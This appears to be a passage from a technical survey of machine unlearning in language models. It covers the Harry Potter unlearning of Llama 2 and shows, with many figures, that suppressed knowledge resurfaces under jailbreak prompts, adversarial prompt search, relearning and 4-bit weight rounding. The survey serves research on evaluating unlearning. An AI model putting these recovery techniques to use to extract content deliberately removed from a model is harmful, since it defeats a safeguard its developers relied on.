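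Completion familiarity is too coarse a measure to track forgetting at the end of the run. A score of 0.007 on 300 prompts is about two points, which could be two completions with a unique name or ten with a telltale theme. The flat score from 80 updates onward therefore can't show whether forgetting had stopped. The scores may also somewhat overstate the forgetting, because Eldan and Russinovich had used GPT-4's grades of the model's completions to guide their choice of training settings. They found those grades inaccurate and checked the final model's completions by hand.

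### Names fade before themes

The paper reports the same kind of measurement for four other prompts. Each row of the next table tracks a word that was likely under the original model, or the word's first token if it has several.

| Word | What the prompt describes | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringotts | A building run by goblins | 0.755 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
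| Dumbledore | The professor in the headmaster's tower | 0.719 | 0.126 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| moving | Pictures in a wizards' newspaper | 0.461 | 0.111 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| forehead | The place of a boy's scar | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.441 | 0.259 | 0.190 |
| magic | What Harry Potter studies | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.076 | 0.000 |

Starting confidence cannot be the main reason some tokens fell quickly. After "Harry Potter studies", the first token of what is presumably "Divination" began at only 0.080 and had dropped out of the list by update 20, while "magic" stayed where it was. The rapid fall of "Gringotts" and "Dumbledore" does fit the pattern in the two-token model, where replacement labels act early on confident predictions.

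A better explanation is the way the labels were made. GPT-4 had to list and replace expressions like "Gringotts" and "Dumbledore". "Magic" and "forehead" are ordinary words, so their labels change only if the original model predicts something else when given the translated passage. A passage about Jon at the Mystic Academy is still about magic, and the dictionary turns "house-elves" into "magic servants", so the labels would often have kept the theme while changing the names. "Moving" doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is also an ordinary word but lost three-quarters of its probability in 20 updates.

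The dictionary may also have left traces. After the prompt about the goblins' building, "Academy" went from being absent from the list to being the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.247. The word doesn't suit a bank, but the model had just learned to write "Mystic Academy" in place of "Hogwarts".

The average hides this difference between names and themes because it gives a unique name five times the weight of a theme. The probability score probably doesn't avoid the problem, because it seems to leave out "forehead", the slowest of the five associations. "Magic" and "forehead" both come from the score's 30 prompts, and after 60 updates they would together contribute about 0.020 to its average, but the published figure is only 0.012. Eldan and Russinovich explicitly class "magic" as specific to the books, so they presumably left out "forehead" as generic.

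A word with a printed probability of 0.000 may still have a small chance of being generated. The lists seem to include only the most likely tokens, since no nonzero probability in the five sets of measurements is below 0.7%, and even "hard", as in "studies hard", drops from 0.031 to 0.000 between two checks. If "magic" still had a probability of 0.5% after 120 updates, it would have a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples.

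### What remained in the generated text

The finished model's completions range from complete invention to an unchanged answer.

| Subject of the prompt | Original model | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter's two best friends | Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger | a talking cat and a dragon |
| Transport for stranded wizards | Knight Bus | Magic Express |
| The goblins' bank | Gringotts Wizarding Bank | the Academy of Magic |
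| Famous fictional schools | Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry | Hogwarts School for Magic |
| The insult for wizards with non-magical parents | Mudblood | Mudblood |

"Magic Express" is weak evidence of residual knowledge, because the prompt had already mentioned wizards and a wand. The talking cat and the dragon are better evidence, because the only hint of fantasy in their prompt is the name Harry Potter. So the model still associated the name with the genre after losing his friends' names.

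In its list of fictional schools, the model named Hogwarts but credited it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) reports more answers of this type from the released model. The model correctly explained that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but attributed it to a "Magic for Good" series. It also said that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, but placed them in the "Harry Roper" series. In these answers, the model still gave the fact after unlearning but no longer connected it to the Harry Potter books.

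Eldan and Russinovich describe such leaks as few and limited to what a reader could learn from Wikipedia. They suspect that the leaks occurred because the forget set covered the books but not the merchandise, the theme park or other parts of the Harry Potter world. They had no access to Llama's training data, so they could not check what else the model was trained on.

This explains some leaks better than others. A novel set at Hogwarts never lists famous fictional schools, so the run may have contained little text that linked such a list to the name "Hogwarts". The insult is harder to explain this way, because characters use it in the books. The dictionary may have lacked the word, in which case the labels would have preserved it. Or the prompt, which reads like a definition, may have differed too much from the scenes used in training. The paper prints only a sample of the dictionary, so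 readers cannot tell whether it includes the word.

Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged the limits of their tests. They compared verifying unlearning to jailbreaking, the search for prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and released the model so that others could look for remaining knowledge.

### Tests of the released model

To choose which passages to test, Shi and colleagues cut the first four books into about 1,000 passages and scored each by the average log-probability of its least predictable tokens. For 188 passages, the unlearned model's score was within about 15% of the original model's. They gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each of these passages and sampled 20 continuations. For ten passages, GPT-4 rated the similarity to the real story at 4 or more out of 5.

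The same filter selected 103 of 1,000 questions about the books. The model's answers to these contained 23% of the reference answer's words on average, compared with 10% for the remaining questions. The filter therefore finds places where unlearning was less effective, though it can also select a passage whose hardest words neither model could predict. Shi and colleagues report no scores for the original model on these tasks, so their results show that some knowledge remained but give little indication of how much.

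Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the released model more systematically. None of the 17 earlier papers they surveyed had tried other languages or jailbreaks. They first remeasured completion familiarity, using a newer version of GPT-4 as the grader, and the unlearned model scored 0.09. This was 77% below the original model's score, which implies that the original scored about 0.39.

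Eldan and Russinovich reported a 98% fall in the score, from 0.290 to 0.007. The two results may differ less than they appear, because the new scores are higher by 0.10 for the original model and 0.08 for the unlearned one. A more lenient grader that gave both models a similar number of undeserved points would produce this pattern. Grading completions from a model that had never seen the books would show whether this happened, but neither team did so.

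Four of the tests tried to raise familiarity above this level:

- **Other languages.** GPT-4 translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Familiarity fell sharply for both models and remained lower for the unlearned one.
- **Jailbreaks.** Two prompts modeled on known jailbreaks raised the unlearned model's familiarity modestly.
- **Reminders.** The model read either the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series before each prompt. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries. Familiarity rose, and the gap to the original model narrowed.
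- **Relearning.** They fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books, using a method that trains a small set of added weights. With 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model came close to the original model's starting level.

The relearning test is hard to interpret because it has no comparison model that was never trained on the books but received the same relearning training. Relearning also takes more updates than unlearning did. With batches of eight five-sentence excerpts, each pass over 8,000 sentences takes 200 updates, compared with 120 for the whole unlearning run.

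The evidence on translated prompts conflicts. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the unlearned model correctly answered questions in Russian that it had failed in English, and cites Lynch and colleagues for the same observation. But Lynch and colleagues concluded that the unlearning had carried over to other languages, though Llama 2's poor Russian and Spanish limited how well they could judge this. Both results can be right, since the first consists of examples of answered questions and the second is an average over completions.

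### When the answer needs no names

Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score favored the unlearning method, because the method trains a model to avoid terms from the books and the score mostly counts such terms. They therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions, which they used in two formats.

In the short-answer format, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. In the two-choice format, where the model only had to reply "A" or "B", the gap between the models was much smaller than on familiarity. The training labels suppress terms from the books, so they have no direct effect on a reply of one letter. The short-answer result is more surprising, because those answers do require names. It suggests that unlearning on story text had little effect on answers to direct questions.

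Scores on the easier two-choice questions overstate both models' knowledge of the books. For example, the choices for the name of Harry's owl are "Hedwig" and "Garfield", so a model that knows Garfield is a cartoon cat can answer correctly without having been trained on the books. In the harder questions, the wrong answers also come from the Harry Potter world.

Lynch and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify the correct choice. On the easy questions, probes were equally accurate on both models, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard questions, supervised probes were somewhat less accurate on the unlearned model, so the run had weakened some of the information the probes used. Like the models' answers, the probes may have relied partly on "Garfield" being out of place in the easy questions.

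Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the probabilities of correct and wrong answers. Unlearning made the correct answers less likely, but they remained clearly more likely than the wrong ones. The researchers also ran an automated search for prompts that forced an affirmative reply, without using the true answer. These prompts drew the correct response from the original model for 57% of items and from the unlearned model for 50%, a relative drop of about an eighth.

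Fine-tuning did outperform a simple instruction in one comparison. When Lynch and colleagues told the original model to behave as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, its familiarity fell, but not as far as the unlearned model's. Fine-tuning also reduced the model's familiarity with English mythology and with the production of the Harry Potter films.

Later evaluations extended this approach. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests should be paired with open-ended questions, and tests models under relearning and weight rounding. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies a varied set of jailbreaks to five unlearning methods and reports the highest accuracy any of them reaches.

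### Ten epochs on four models

In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) repeated the replacement-label method with much more training. They kept the learning rate at 0.000001 but trained for ten epochs in batches of two. If they also used blocks of 512 tokens, they made about 30,000 updates. They applied the method to OPT-2.7B, two sizes of Llama 2 and the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

They tested each model on 251 prompts, nearly all from the original list of 300, and counted a leak whenever a completion contained a correct reference to the books that was absent from the prompt. They then repeated the test with an automated search, which added text to each prompt until the model produced a leak or the search ran out of attempts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to a leak.

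| Model | Original, plain prompts | Unlearned, plain prompts | Unlearned, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 |

For Llama-2-7B, the longer run removed every leak on plain prompts. The two stronger models still leaked on 22% and 42% as many prompts as they had before unlearning. All four models had the same settings, so some may have needed a higher learning rate or a different value of $\alpha$, neither of which To and Le varied.

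The figures in the last column, which To and Le take as evidence of concealed knowledge, are probably inflated. The search rewards replies that begin by naming Harry Potter, and the grading instructions allow that name to count as a leak, so the search can produce some of the leaks it is meant to detect. To and Le also did not run the search on the original models or on a model trained without the books. OPT-2.7B revealed nothing on plain prompts even before unlearning but still reached 5.2% under the search, which suggests that much of the 8.4% for Llama-2-7B could appear without substantial knowledge of the books. The rates above 50% are too high to explain this way, but without controls they can't be used to estimate how much knowledge remains.

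In text produced during the search, the unlearned Llama-2-7B showed another kind of partial recall, using a term from the books without its exact meaning. When asked about Quidditch, its answer gave "Quaffles" as the name for all four balls in the game, but only one of them is called a Quaffle in the books.

Ten epochs of gradient ascent or NPO destroyed every model's ability to predict ordinary text. The same number of epochs with replacement labels left average benchmark accuracy within about two percentage points of the original on OPT-2.7B and both Llama 2 models, so a developer can at least try a long run with this method.

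### What more training could remove

In the original run, "magic" lost most of its probability between updates 60 and 100, so what remained of it at update 60 was due to too few updates, and continuing at the same learning rate removed it. The probability of "forehead" was still falling at the end, from 0.208 to 0.190 over the last 20 updates, and more training would probably lower it further. It should not fall to zero, because a model never trained on the books would also sometimes predict "forehead" as the place for a scar. More passes over the forget set might also remove names that survive because they are rare in it.

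Extra epochs won't remove the themes if the labels describe magic academies and fortune elixirs, because they teach the model to keep writing about them. Replacing the labels would help more than training for longer. The same applies to any term missing from the dictionary, since the original model may still predict it in the translated text. The reinforced model might help identify some of these terms, but not those that the original model already predicts with near certainty.

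There is little reason to expect longer training on story text to remove the model's ability to pick the right answer to a trivia question. The released model had already reached a completion familiarity of 0.007 while performing about as well as the original on short answers. Nobody has published trivia scores at successive points in the run, so the scores might still begin to fall later. Adding question-answer pairs with generic labels to the forget set would address the problem more directly.

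Facts that appear nowhere in the forget set, such as details of the theme park, receive no labels, so more updates can affect them only through weights they share with the books. The fall in familiarity with film production suggests that this happens, but knowledge of English mythology declined too. A longer run might therefore weaken facts outside the forget set, but also damage knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove.

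## Rounding the weights to four bits: how small changes are undone

Storing an unlearned model's weights less precisely can make it reproduce its forget set again, without further training. Developers routinely reduce precision this way to save memory. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits.

The technique, quantization, lays a grid of evenly spaced values over a group of weights and replaces each weight with the nearest value on the grid. With $N$ bits, the step $\Delta$ between grid values and the rounded weight $Q(w)$ are

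$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}, \qquad Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right).$$

Four bits allow 16 different values and eight bits allow 256.

Quantization is a clean test for residual knowledge because, unlike relearning, it involves no training that could supply the knowledge. If the model reproduces an unlearned passage after rounding, the information must still have been in the weights.

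Because rounding may also change how well the model answers questions in general, *Open-MMUnlearning* counts a higher score after rounding as recovery of the target only if scores on a matched control set do not shift by a similar amount. A model that still does not give the target answers after rounding has passed only a weak test, because rounding is just one of many ways to disturb the weights.

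### Six methods before and after rounding

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that introduced NPO, ran this test on both halves of MUSE in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. For the news half, the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BBC articles published after the model's release. For the books half, they had fine-tuned ICLM-7B on the Harry Potter novels (the forget set) and pages from a fan encyclopedia (the retain set). ICLM-7B's pretraining data did not include the novels. Because both models learned the target texts in fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned only on the retain set can serve as the retrained reference.

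The six methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone, with a retain loss, or with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. All runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 and lasted ten epochs for news and five for books.

The table shows ROUGE scores for the books, multiplied by 100, at full precision and after 4-bit rounding. The recitation column shows how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels match the original text. The other two columns show scores for its answers to questions about the forget set and the retain set.

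| Model | Recitation | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |

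At full precision, the model trained by gradient ascent with the penalty recited the novels about as badly as the reference. After rounding, it scored 75.6, which is 86% of the way from the rounded reference to the rounded original. Its score on retain questions also rose, so by the control-set rule some of the improvement is not specific to the novels. But general ability can't explain the recitation, because the rounded reference answers retain questions better and still recites hardly anything.

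A later table in the same paper gives different full-precision scores for this run, including 23.8 for recitation, but the same scores after the weights are rounded. The recovery is large whichever full-precision scores are used.

Rounding to eight bits made little difference, with recitation under gradient ascent with the penalty going from 13.0 to 12.4. At four bits, the choice of rounding procedure hardly mattered. On the news data, plain rounding gave a recitation score of 33.8, while AWQ and GPTQ, which use samples of general text to limit the damage from rounding, gave 33.7 and 33.2.

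Zhang and colleagues report that methods with a retain term kept 21% of the target knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The two percentages seem to have different baselines. For gradient ascent with the penalty on the books, they give 89% after rounding, which is 75.6 divided by the rounded original's 85.3. Dividing by the unrounded original's score gives 76%. With the unrounded original as the baseline throughout, the average of the two forget scores over all eight runs with a retain term rises from 23% before rounding to 62% after.

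The choice of baseline also explains a lower estimate for the news data. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to 54%, which matches the news recitation scores divided by the unrounded original model's score. Dividing by the rounded original's score is a better test of whether rounding undid the unlearning, while dividing by the unrounded original's score shows how much a user could extract compared with before unlearning and rounding.

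Rounding restored no knowledge after gradient ascent without a retain term, but only because the training had destroyed the model, which scored zero on both forget and retain questions at every precision. The model trained using NPO without a retain term also scored zero on all three news measures at full precision. After 4-bit rounding, it scored 16.2 on recitation, 25.4 on forget questions and 27.9 on retain questions, so despite its earlier zeros it still held some of the knowledge it was meant to forget and some it was meant to retain.

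Another test used RWKU, a benchmark of facts that models learn in pretraining about 200 famous people. The original model scored 76.4 on direct questions. Rounding to four bits raised the score from 27.6 to 49.3 after gradient ascent, from 25.7 to 47.3 after refusal training, and only from 36.1 to 42.7 after NPO. Even before rounding, the refusal-trained model scored 76.6 on fill-in-the-blank prompts, not far below the original's 85.9. Refusal training had similarly left biography completion intact in the experiment by Krishnan and colleagues.

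### How far a weight has to move

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight changes. If nearly every weight rounds to the same value as before unlearning, the rounded unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original. In their example, the largest weight is 200, which makes the step between rounded values 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. They write in one place that a change must exceed the step to affect the rounded weight, and in another that the threshold is half a step, or 12.5 at 4 bits.

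Whether a change survives rounding also depends on where the weight starts, so neither threshold is correct. All weights from −12.5 up to 12.5 round to 0. Moving a weight from 12 to 13 therefore changes its rounded value from 0 to 25, while moving it from −12 to 12, which is 24 times as far, leaves the rounded value at 0.

If a weight's position within its interval is random, a movement $d$ smaller than the step changes the rounded value with probability

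$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{d}{\Delta}.$$

A movement of 0.5 therefore has a 2% chance of changing the 4-bit value and a 32% chance of changing the 8-bit value.

The learning rate directly affects $d$. Zhang and colleagues note that the MUSE benchmark used a peak rate of 0.00001, TOFU used rates from 0.0000005 to 0.00001, and RWKU searched between 0.00000001 and 0.00001. Ordinary training uses higher rates, such as 0.0003 for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and 0.0001 for a 13-billion-weight GPT-3. These are 30 and 10 times the highest unlearning rate.

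By the earlier bound on weight displacement, a 65-update run at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves a weight by about 0.00065 at most. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the 4-bit step is 0.01, and at most about 6.5% of the weights would change their rounded value. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the limit would be 65%.

Measured weight changes are even smaller. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared the weights of Llama-2-7B before and after gradient ascent with a retain loss on the MUSE news data. The weights moved by 0.00003 on average, and 83% of them did not change. When each weight matrix had its own rounding grid, 99.94% of the weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

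### Why small changes might still survive

These percentages make the recovery look inevitable, but the probability formula points to a complication. A weight that crosses a boundary moves by a whole step, so the average change in its rounded value is

$$\frac{d}{\Delta} \times \Delta = d.$$

Rounding cancels the movement of most weights and exaggerates the movement of a few. If the weights' positions within the rounding intervals are random, rounding should roughly preserve the total movement in the intended direction over billions of weights.

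Two results suggest that small changes can survive rounding, the first of them at eight bits. Mishra and Mehreen found that 99% of the weights kept the same value at eight bits too. Yet Zhang and colleagues, using the same method, dataset and learning rate, found that 8-bit rounding barely affected forgetting. It moved the score on forget questions from 28.9 to 26.9, whereas 4-bit rounding raised it to 50.1. The two groups may have used different 8-bit grids, but the original behavior does not necessarily return when 99% of the weights are unchanged.

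The second result is the original model's score in the table. That model learned the Harry Potter novels over five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the runs that later removed them used the same rate and number of epochs. Each epoch of learning also covered the retain set, so learning probably involved more updates. Four-bit rounding left most of the model's ability to recite the novels intact. In these models, then, the small changes that stored the novels survived rounding far better than those that suppressed them.

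Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this difference. They argue that unlearning ends in a "sharp" region, where the model stays unlearned only if the weights remain close to their exact values. Let $e$ be the list of rounding errors. The loss after rounding is approximately

$$L(w+e) \approx L(w) + g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ its curvature, which describes how quickly the slope changes. If the errors are independent and average zero, the slope term largely cancels over many weights. The curvature term does not cancel, and it grows with the square of the step. Since the 4-bit step is 16 times the 8-bit step, the term is 256 times as large at four bits, which would explain why the damage appears so suddenly between the two.

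Direct evidence for sharpness is limited. Wang and colleagues plotted the forget and retain losses along two random directions around one unlearned news model, and the forget loss changed much faster. Nobody has measured whether small weight changes or sharpness accounts for more of the recovery. The two explanations are compatible, because a run that makes small, finely balanced adjustments would also leave the model in a sharp region.

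### Larger updates to fewer modules

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called SURE, which makes the weight changes larger. Raising the learning rate for the whole model does too much damage, so SURE trains only the modules, such as attention heads or feed-forward layers, where the forget loss has the largest gradients. The reported runs trained between 1% and 10% of the modules at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate of the original runs.

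With gradient ascent and the penalty, SURE reduced recitation of the books after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the rounded reference's 13.6. With NPO and a retain loss, recitation fell from 66.0 to zero. SURE was less effective against knowledge the model could express in other words. With SURE, NPO and the penalty, the model scored 36.9 on forget questions after rounding, almost the same as the rounded original's 36.8.

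The next table compares how gradient ascent with the penalty scores on the news data after the weights are rounded. It includes a second remedy, from Wang and colleagues, which simulates rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

| News, after 4-bit rounding | Recitation | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
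| Retrained reference | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| No remedy | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Both remedies bring the forget scores near the reference, but the model also loses knowledge it should have kept. On retain questions, it scores 14 points below the reference with SURE and about 8 points below with the other method.

Other abilities sometimes declined much more. With SURE added to gradient ascent and a retain loss on the books, the full-precision model's score on a test of truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its trivia score fell from 6.7 to zero. Its score on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from 22.8 to 29.2, so the damage would not have been visible from that exam alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is very sensitive to its settings and can produce unstable models.

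Training every module at the higher rate was usually worse than restricting the updates with SURE. For gradient ascent with the penalty, the model scored 1.6 on retain questions at full precision when every module was trained and 46.5 when SURE restricted the updates. NPO with a retain loss was an exception and kept more retain knowledge without the restriction.

SURE comes close to the earlier test for updates that are too small, which raises the learning rate while keeping the run length fixed. The drop in recitation suggests that small updates were part of the problem, but the runs also differed in which modules they trained and how heavily they weighted the retain term, so the learning rate may not explain the whole drop.

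### QUAIL and the limits of a margin on outputs

Mishra and Mehreen tried to enlarge the weight changes indirectly. Their method, also called QUAIL, adds a hinge loss that penalizes any logit on forget texts that is still within 0.5 of its value under the original model. If unlearning has moved the logit of token $k$ by a distance $m_k$, the penalty for that token is

$$\max(0,\; 0.5 - m_k),$$

and the loss is the average penalty over all possible tokens. Mishra and Mehreen argue that a gap of this size in the logits requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries.

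Tiny coordinated changes to many weights can shift a logit by 0.5 even when nearly every weight still rounds to the same four-bit value.

The published scores give little support to the claim that QUAIL preserves forgetting at four bits. On the news data, gradient ascent with a retain loss but no hinge scored 24.4 on recitation and 49.5 on forget questions after rounding. With the hinge, the ten combinations of settings scored from 24.2 to 37.0 on recitation and from 47.4 to 53.1 on forget questions. The best hinge variant was barely better than no hinge, and several were close to the rounded original model, which scored 36.2 and 54.4 without unlearning.

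Mishra and Mehreen single out a setting with good privacy and retain scores at full precision. But that model still scored 54.7 on forget questions before rounding, so it had not unlearned much. In a second experiment, on tweets labeled as true or false, the original model had a recitation score of 16.2. The unlearned models scored between 16.4 and 17.7 with and without rounding, so there was no forgetting for rounding to undo.

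### Models that stay unlearned after rounding

Other experiments from 2026 show that unlearning can persist after 4-bit rounding. Several use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, agrees that fine-tuning all the weights produces changes too small to survive 4-bit rounding, and concentrates unlearning in adapters instead. With NPO and a retain loss on the MUSE books, this raised the 4-bit model's score on retain questions from 50.2 to 58.1. For gradient ascent with the penalty, Barros reports both forget scores near zero.

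Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found recovery with adapters only under certain conditions. They unlearned the 10% TOFU set in an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, using 300 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005. After gradient ascent, simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters raised accuracy on the forget set from 0.028 to 0.262 and hardly changed it on the retain set. The recovery disappeared when they merged the adapters into the main weights and applied a real 4-bit format. This is consistent with Barros's results, and it means the same unlearning run can pass or fail depending on how the developer stores the model.

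Khan and Sohel's results for 8-bit rounding require more caution. They call it harmless because simulated rounding gave every method a forget accuracy of exactly zero, including NPO, which had left accuracy at 0.636 before rounding. A harmless change would have left that figure about the same, so the simulation probably broke the models.

Khan and Sohel also trained a model to stay unlearned after rounding, by applying gradient ascent to a simulated 4-bit copy alongside the full-precision model. Forget accuracy stayed at about 0.04 at both precisions, but retain accuracy fell from about 0.52 to 0.045. Stronger retain pressure prevented any forgetting. They conclude that current methods cannot combine strong forgetting, useful general knowledge and resistance to 4-bit rounding. Their experiments support this for the adapters they rounded, but the merged models are an exception to any broader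 claim.

MASC, the method with automatic stopping, also held up well without special provision for rounding. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding raised its score on news forget questions by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the rounded reference's 35.4. On the books, the score fell to 25.5, about one point above the reference. Recitation stayed below the reference on both the news and the books.

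*KUDA* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that changes internal activations. It reports no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge on MUSE or WMDP at eight or four bits, but some loss of general ability at four bits. Changing activations does not guarantee this result. Zhang and colleagues rounded models unlearned with RMU, which also changes activations, and found that they performed poorly on the forgetting measures for the books.

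## Tracing the change inside the model: which components unlearning alters

Rounding can bring back an unlearned passage, but it doesn't show which parts of the network had suppressed it. To find those parts, researchers have replaced pieces of an unlearned model with the matching pieces of the original and checked whether the old answers return. In most of this work, they conclude that unlearning leaves the stored facts largely in place and changes how strongly the model draws on them.

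### How a feed-forward layer stores a fact

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B), and each layer adds to a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's hidden state separately. Researchers believe the feed-forward parts hold most of a model's factual knowledge.

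A common interpretation treats the feed-forward part as a memory with many entries. Entry $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which responds to some pattern in the hidden state $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which makes certain next tokens more likely. The output is

$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $f$ is a fixed function and the coefficient $m_i$ sets how strongly the model uses entry $i$.

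Unlearning could stop a model from naming Harry Potter's friend Ron by shrinking a coefficient or by altering a value vector. Suppose one entry has a coefficient of 4 and its value vector adds 2 to the logit of "Ron" per unit, for a total of 8. Unlearning lowers the coefficient to 1 and the value vector's contribution per unit to 1.98, so the total falls to 1.98. Restoring the old value vector raises the total only to 2, while restoring the old coefficient instead raises it to 7.92.

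### Swapping parts back in

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) carried out both kinds of replacement on OLMo-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They chose ten well-known concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter, Star Wars and eBay. The forget texts came from OLMo's pretraining corpus and a public replica of Llama's. The unlearning methods were gradient difference and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

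In activation patching, the researcher runs both models on the same input and copies chosen activations from the original into the unlearned model while it computes. Parameter restoration copies weights instead. Hong and colleagues patched the coefficients and the attention outputs, and restored the weights that make up the value vectors, five consecutive layers at a time. They scored each replacement by how far it moved the logits back towards the original model's:

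$$\text{recovery score} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error after the replacement}}{\text{squared error before it}}.$$

The errors are averages over 30 generated tokens and ten questions per concept. A score of 0 means the replacement did nothing, and 1 means the logits match the original's. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.8 means the typical logit gap is about 55% smaller than without the replacement, and a score of 0.3 means it is only 16% smaller.

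A replacement in one layer also changes the input to later layers, so attention outputs from before unlearning can help restore the coefficients in those layers. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment while holding the other components at their unlearned values.

| Taken from the original model | Others free to change | Others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
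| Attention outputs | above 0.3 in middle layers, above 0.4 in deep ones | up to about 0.08 (Llama) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or above | 0.8 or above |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 at the peak | – |

Hong and colleagues conclude that most of the unlearning effect comes from the coefficients in the last layers, and that the knowledge remains in the value vectors. They suggest that fine-tuning changes the coefficients because this adapts the model faster than rewriting what the value vectors encode.

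### What the patching experiments leave open

The coefficient result is good evidence that the value vectors in the last layers still work, because the logits recovered with the unlearned value vectors in place. It is weaker evidence about where training changed the weights. A coefficient depends on the hidden state, and therefore on every earlier layer. Copying a coefficient back cancels the effect of many earlier weight changes at once, while restoring the value vectors cancels only the changes to one matrix in each of five layers. Restoring the key vectors would be a fairer comparison, but Hong and colleagues did not do this.

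Patching can also copy the answer in from the original model. A model never trained on Harry Potter would still have value vectors that promote "Ron", since it is an ordinary name. Given the original model's last-layer coefficients, it might well output "Ron" too. Patching a retrained reference in the same way would show how much of the recovery comes from the copied activations. This test would take little compute with TOFU's invented authors.

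Other experiments suggest that unlearning also depends on changes to earlier layers. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports large gradients in the final layers but poor unlearning when training could update only the last two.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced part of the effect to attention. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The sign shows whether the neuron promotes the answer (positive) or suppresses it (negative). They made a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model unlearn facts about celebrities. Most unlearning methods increased suppressing influence more than they reduced promoting influence. With the gradient difference method, promoting influence fell only in the last layers, and the new suppression arose mainly in the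 attention weights that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

Changes in attention could produce the pattern that Hong and colleagues found. If attention stops carrying the name "Harry Potter" to the position where the model answers, the hidden state there changes, and so do the later coefficients. Copying the old coefficients back would then repair the output without repairing the attention. Holding the coefficients fixed blocks the main route by which restored attention could help. The effect may therefore begin partly in attention and become visible in the last layers' coefficients. The two groups studied different models and facts, so this is only a possible reconciliation.

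Yang and colleagues also read predictions directly from the middle and later layers. In layers 18 to 27, the model unlearned with gradient difference favored the right answer over a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. A model without the knowledge should do so about 50% of the time, so these layers still distinguished the two answers but usually preferred the wrong one.

### Recovery without copying the original's answers

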